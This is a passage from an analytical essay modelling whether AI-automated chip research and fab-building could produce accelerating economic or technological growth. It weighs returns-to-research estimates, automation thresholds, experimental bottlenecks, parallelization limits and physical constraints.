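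The labour share of 0.6 is plausible. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses American and OECD statistics to put labour at about two-thirds of research spending across all fields, which would make r about 3.3 instead of 3, but chip research may use more equipment than average. Multiplying by 0.6 assumes that labour stays equally useful as it becomes abundant. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is 0.5 and the equipment stays fixed, r for labour alone falls from 3 to 1 once research labour has grown sixfold. The fall might be slower because some of that equipment is computers, which would improve along with the chips.

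The doubling from 3 to 6 is harder to check, but Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI development and the economy affect each other, allows a rough test. It assumes that a tenfold increase in the compute used to train an AI system can replace a 10- to 100-fold increase in the compute used to run it. Doubling training compute is therefore equivalent to one or two doublings of running capacity. Better chips also double running capacity directly, which brings the total to two or three doublings and puts Forethought's factor of 2 at the low end. But this trade-off holds only over a few orders of magnitude, and it describes performance on given tasks, which may be a poor guide to how much a better AI system contributes to chip research.

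The last adjustment is a guess about the future, and it matters less than the starting value of r. The three adjustments together multiply r by 0.8, so the result exceeds 1 only if the starting value exceeds 1.25. The next table applies them to some of the lower estimates from earlier sections.

| Starting estimate | Initial r | Labour only | With better models | With harder ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
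| Forethought's figure | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Transistors per dollar of wafer, 16 nm to 3 nm | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| General-purpose processors, 1988–2014 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Planned transistor density, N2 to A14 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The last column may be too pessimistic for recent transistors, because their initial r already includes some of the growing difficulty. Acceleration seems likely unless future chips depend mainly on density. Without the doubling for better models, only Forethought's own starting value would keep r above 1 after the other adjustments.

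### A lower figure from GATE

The default settings of *GATE* give a research return of about 1.8 for chips. That figure also starts from Davidson's 5.2, so it is not independent evidence. Epoch AI took a λ of 0.4 from research on the chess program Stockfish, which had the best data, and divided it by 5.2 to get a β of 0.0769. It then multiplied λ by 0.35 to account for how much extra labour a given increase in research spending provides. This lowers λ to 0.14, and 0.14 ÷ 0.0769 is about 1.8.

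The 1.8 is thus a return to research spending, whereas Forethought's 3 is a return to research labour. An elasticity of 0.35 means that doubling spending raises the labour input by only 27 percent. That could happen if companies compete for a limited number of experts, but AI researchers would ease that shortage. The adjustment also seems to correct for the same problem twice, because Davidson measured his 5.2 against spending, so it already reflects any tendency for extra money to buy less than proportionally more labour. For both reasons, 1.8 is probably too low for an industry in which AI does the research.

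GATE's treatment of physical limits is more useful. It sets a ceiling on computing per dollar, by default five orders of magnitude above the starting level, and multiplies growth by the share of those orders of magnitude that remains. After the first tenfold gain, four of the five remain, so growth is 20 percent slower than it would be without a ceiling.

Suppose research spending rises in proportion to computing per dollar. With GATE's λ of 0.14, the first tenfold gain would speed up growth by about 16 percent if there were no ceiling. With the ceiling, growth slows by about 7 percent, even though r starts at 1.8. With λ at 0.4 and the same β, growth would keep accelerating until computing per dollar had risen by about 3.7 orders of magnitude. An r modestly above 1 may therefore produce no acceleration when a limit is already close enough to slow progress.

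### Robots that build fabs

The chip-production loop needs much more automation, because robots would have to mine and transport materials, build and run the fabs, and make more robots. Forethought argues that twice as many robots could build twice as much, which gives at least constant returns. If the robots also improve robot technology, returns are increasing. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration from this loop alone at about 80 percent.

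The argument for constant returns is again replication, and the evidence on fabs supports it, since b is close to 1 for an industry of today's size. AI would also remove one of the main obstacles to copying a fab, because a company can't copy its experienced engineers but can copy a trained AI model as easily as a recipe.

Constant returns to physical inputs alone would produce steady exponential growth, so acceleration depends on improvements in technology. The relevant r covers robots, mining, construction and everything else in the production loop, so it may be closer to the economy-wide 0.32 than to the figure for chips. If r is 0.32, returns are increasing overall only if doubling the physical inputs raises physical output by more than 60 percent.

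Growth could be very fast even without increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, and that a dollar spent on AI hardware bought 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year. Running an AI worker as efficient as a brain would then take about $15,000 of hardware. In their model, with fixed technology and constant returns, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output grows by more than 30 percent a year at that cost. If the cost fell to $6,000, investing about 10 percent would be enough. Cheaper chips therefore speed up growth by making AI workers cheaper, even if those workers do no research.

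The loops can also reinforce one another. If λ is 1 and the supply of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency times chip performance, the r values add up. A software r of 0.6 and a chip r of 0.6 would each be too low for acceleration, but their sum of 1.2 would be high enough. Forethought therefore gives higher odds to combinations: 75 percent for software and chip technology, and 90 percent for all three loops, including production. These estimates are not independent, because every loop is weaker if greater intelligence turns out to help little with research.

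### How much automation is enough

AI could start the loop before it does all the work. Davidson and colleagues, in their 2026 model of linked research sectors, derive a condition for explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. With their estimates, it is

f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1.

Each f is the share of work that AI has automated in one sector: software research (S), hardware research (H), general research (A) or goods production (Y). The coefficients measure how strongly automation in each sector feeds back into growth.

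If AI automates only hardware research, the condition becomes 5f_H > 1, so automating more than 20 percent of it is enough. This threshold depends entirely on the coefficient of 5, rising to 25 percent with a coefficient of 4 and 53 percent with 1.9. With a coefficient of 0.9, even complete automation of hardware research would not be enough by itself.

Davidson and colleagues infer the recent growth of hardware research effort from r rather than measuring it, so their calibration can't serve as a check on r. For example, if chip performance per dollar grows by 40 percent a year, an r of 5 implies that research effort grows by 8 percent a year. If research effort has actually grown by 20 percent a year during the AI boom, r is 2 and the threshold is 50 percent.

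Their main simulation depends less on the hardware coefficient of 5. It combines full automation of software research with 5 percent automation in the other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. In the condition above, those shares give a sum of 1.33. Software research alone contributes 1, so even a small contribution from elsewhere takes the total past the threshold. Changing the hardware coefficient from 5 to 2 lowers the sum to 1.18. But if the software coefficient were 0.8, the sum would be 1.13 with a hardware coefficient of 5 and 0.98 with a coefficient of 2, so whether growth was explosive would depend on the hardware coefficient.

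### AI in chip design today

AI already does some of the work of designing chips. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of its AI processors. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, proposed a simplification to a matrix-multiplication circuit, and Google adopted it in 2025. These are single steps in a long process. A value for f_H would also have to cover architecture, testing, transistor research and toolmaking, with each task weighted by its contribution to better chips.

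The effect of AI on AI research is easier to estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that software progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-unit rise in a standard index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a figure of about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. This rough estimate suggests that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, although the effect has been growing.

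Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. Chip researchers learn much of their specialised knowledge through apprenticeship, and most work outside AI companies, so AI developers have less data to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and engineers often need physical experiments to test an idea. But if r for chips is near 5, the loop can sustain itself with a much weaker response to AI in chip research than in software research.

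Early automation could produce a burst of progress that soon fades. Cunningham and colleagues describe such "growth spurts" for algorithms, which occur when AI improves only some parts of a system or when those parts are close to a limit. Chip design has similar limits. For example, Nvidia's matrix instructions can save only a little more energy. For the acceleration to last, AI would also have to speed up work on transistors, materials and manufacturing equipment.

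### Experiments and tasks that resist automation

A new transistor has to go through a fab before anyone knows whether it works, and more intelligence does not make wafers move through it faster. Benjamin Jones models this problem by treating research as a set of interdependent tasks, with a parameter θ that measures how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. In a study he cites of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median field, which is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The study varied the people doing the research rather than the machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

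With θ at −1, making AI infinitely good at some tasks speeds up research by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−2),

where s is the share of the research budget that those tasks used to take. If AI and other machines became infinitely productive at the third of research spending that does not go on labour, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Automating human tasks matters much more. If these perfect machines also took over a quarter of human research tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, it would be 225 times as fast.

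Forethought estimates that labour takes 60 percent of the budget for chip research. If AI did all of that work at no cost, and experiments and equipment stayed as productive as they are now, the formula implies that research would speed up by a factor of 0.4^(−2), or 6.25. This assumes that companies use the money saved on salaries to buy more equipment. If the amount of equipment stays the same, the factor is only 2.5.

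The history of chip research suggests that such bottlenecks are real. Chip designers relied heavily on ever cheaper computers between 1971 and 2014, yet the industry needed far more research to keep transistor counts growing at the same rate. If cheap computing could easily have replaced people and experiments, progress should have accelerated. However, computers then could not do most of an engineer's work. AI that could do it would remove one of the main bottlenecks, and experiments would be the next.

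Even if the need for experiments prevents runaway acceleration, decades of ordinary progress could still happen in one decade, which may be enough to bring chips close to their physical limits. At 35 percent a year, a 200-fold improvement takes about 15 years. If effective research rose 6.25-fold at once and then stayed flat, the law of motion implies that the same improvement would take about 4 years with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, or 9 years with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.08.

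### Limits to parallel research

A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can speed up technological progress only so much. This important limit is missing from standard growth models, in which enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. For example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in sequence.

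Better tools raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Simulators allow them to test ideas in parallel, for instance, and software can coordinate teams of AI agents. Trammell describes three possible outcomes:

- If this capacity for parallel work grows at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard result holds.
- If it grows more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
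- If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

The law of motion gives a less demanding threshold for chips. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows in proportion to Q^p, where Q is chip performance, and AI supplies as many researchers as the industry can use. Progress accelerates only if λp is greater than β, so p must exceed 1/r. If r is 5, each doubling of performance must allow at least 15 percent more researchers to work productively, and if r is 1.9, at least 44 percent more. The higher r is, the more coordination problems can limit the number of useful researchers without preventing acceleration.

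AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share their results immediately. But the copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers could make AI teams more varied, and he expects they eventually will.

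Trammell gives no estimate for chips, and the past provides little guidance. Chip research grew by about 7 percent a year, which gave companies decades to learn how to organise it, whereas AI could increase the number of researchers a hundredfold within a few years. Simulation would help designers make use of the extra researchers, but process engineers have to wait for test wafers, so adding more of them may help little.

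### Natural resources and the cost of haste

Robots can't make more land or ore. If such natural resources contribute a fixed share of output, and all other inputs can be doubled, b equals 1 minus that share. With r at 0.32 for the wider economy, returns are increasing as long as the share is below 32 percent. *GATE* has a default share of zero and allows values up to 30 percent, so returns are increasing throughout its range, but only barely at the top.

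That calculation assumes that producers can keep substituting other inputs for the scarce one. If substitution is harder, even a fixed input with a small weight eventually caps output. Forethought replies that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce raw materials. This is a good reply for gradual growth but a weaker one for an industry that doubles every year, because in the past people had decades to find new deposits and substitutes. Energy seems less limiting, since Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth.

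Rapid expansion is also expensive. GATE assumes that the cost of adding computing capacity rises steeply with the rate of expansion. With its default settings, the cost per unit of new capacity is multiplied by

[(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8x,

where x is the capacity added each year as a fraction of what already exists. Adding 20 percent a year makes each unit 1.8 times as expensive, adding 50 percent makes it 3.8 times as expensive, and adding 100 percent makes it 10 times as expensive.

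These costs look too high for AI chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which implies a cost multiple of more than 10, higher than even the ratio of the B200's price to its production cost. But some of the growth came from factories switching capacity from other products. An industry that had to build every fab and machine from scratch could face costs closer to GATE's.

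### How short each round can become

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme version of the chip loop in 1985. Suppose AIs doing chip research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. A fixed delay rules it out, as the earlier delay formula also implies. Even a shrinking delay may not be enough, because if the hundredth round takes a hundredth as long as the first, and the thousandth a thousandth as long, the total time still grows without limit. Ord thinks a minimum time per round is likely, in which case growth would accelerate for a while, settle at a faster exponential rate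 and finally slow as it approached a limit.

The minimum time to produce a new generation of chips could be substantial. Processing and packaging an advanced wafer can take 26 weeks. If design took no time and each new generation doubled performance, performance could double at most twice a year unless manufacturing also became faster. A new kind of lithography would take much longer to develop.

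A six-month minimum for each doubling, however, adds little to the total time. In the fastest case in the first table, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, only the fourth and later doublings take less than six months. Holding those at six months lengthens the time for all seven from 4.6 years to 5.8. With λ = 0.4, the seventh doubling still takes slightly more than six months, so the minimum has no effect before chips approach the limits of current technology.
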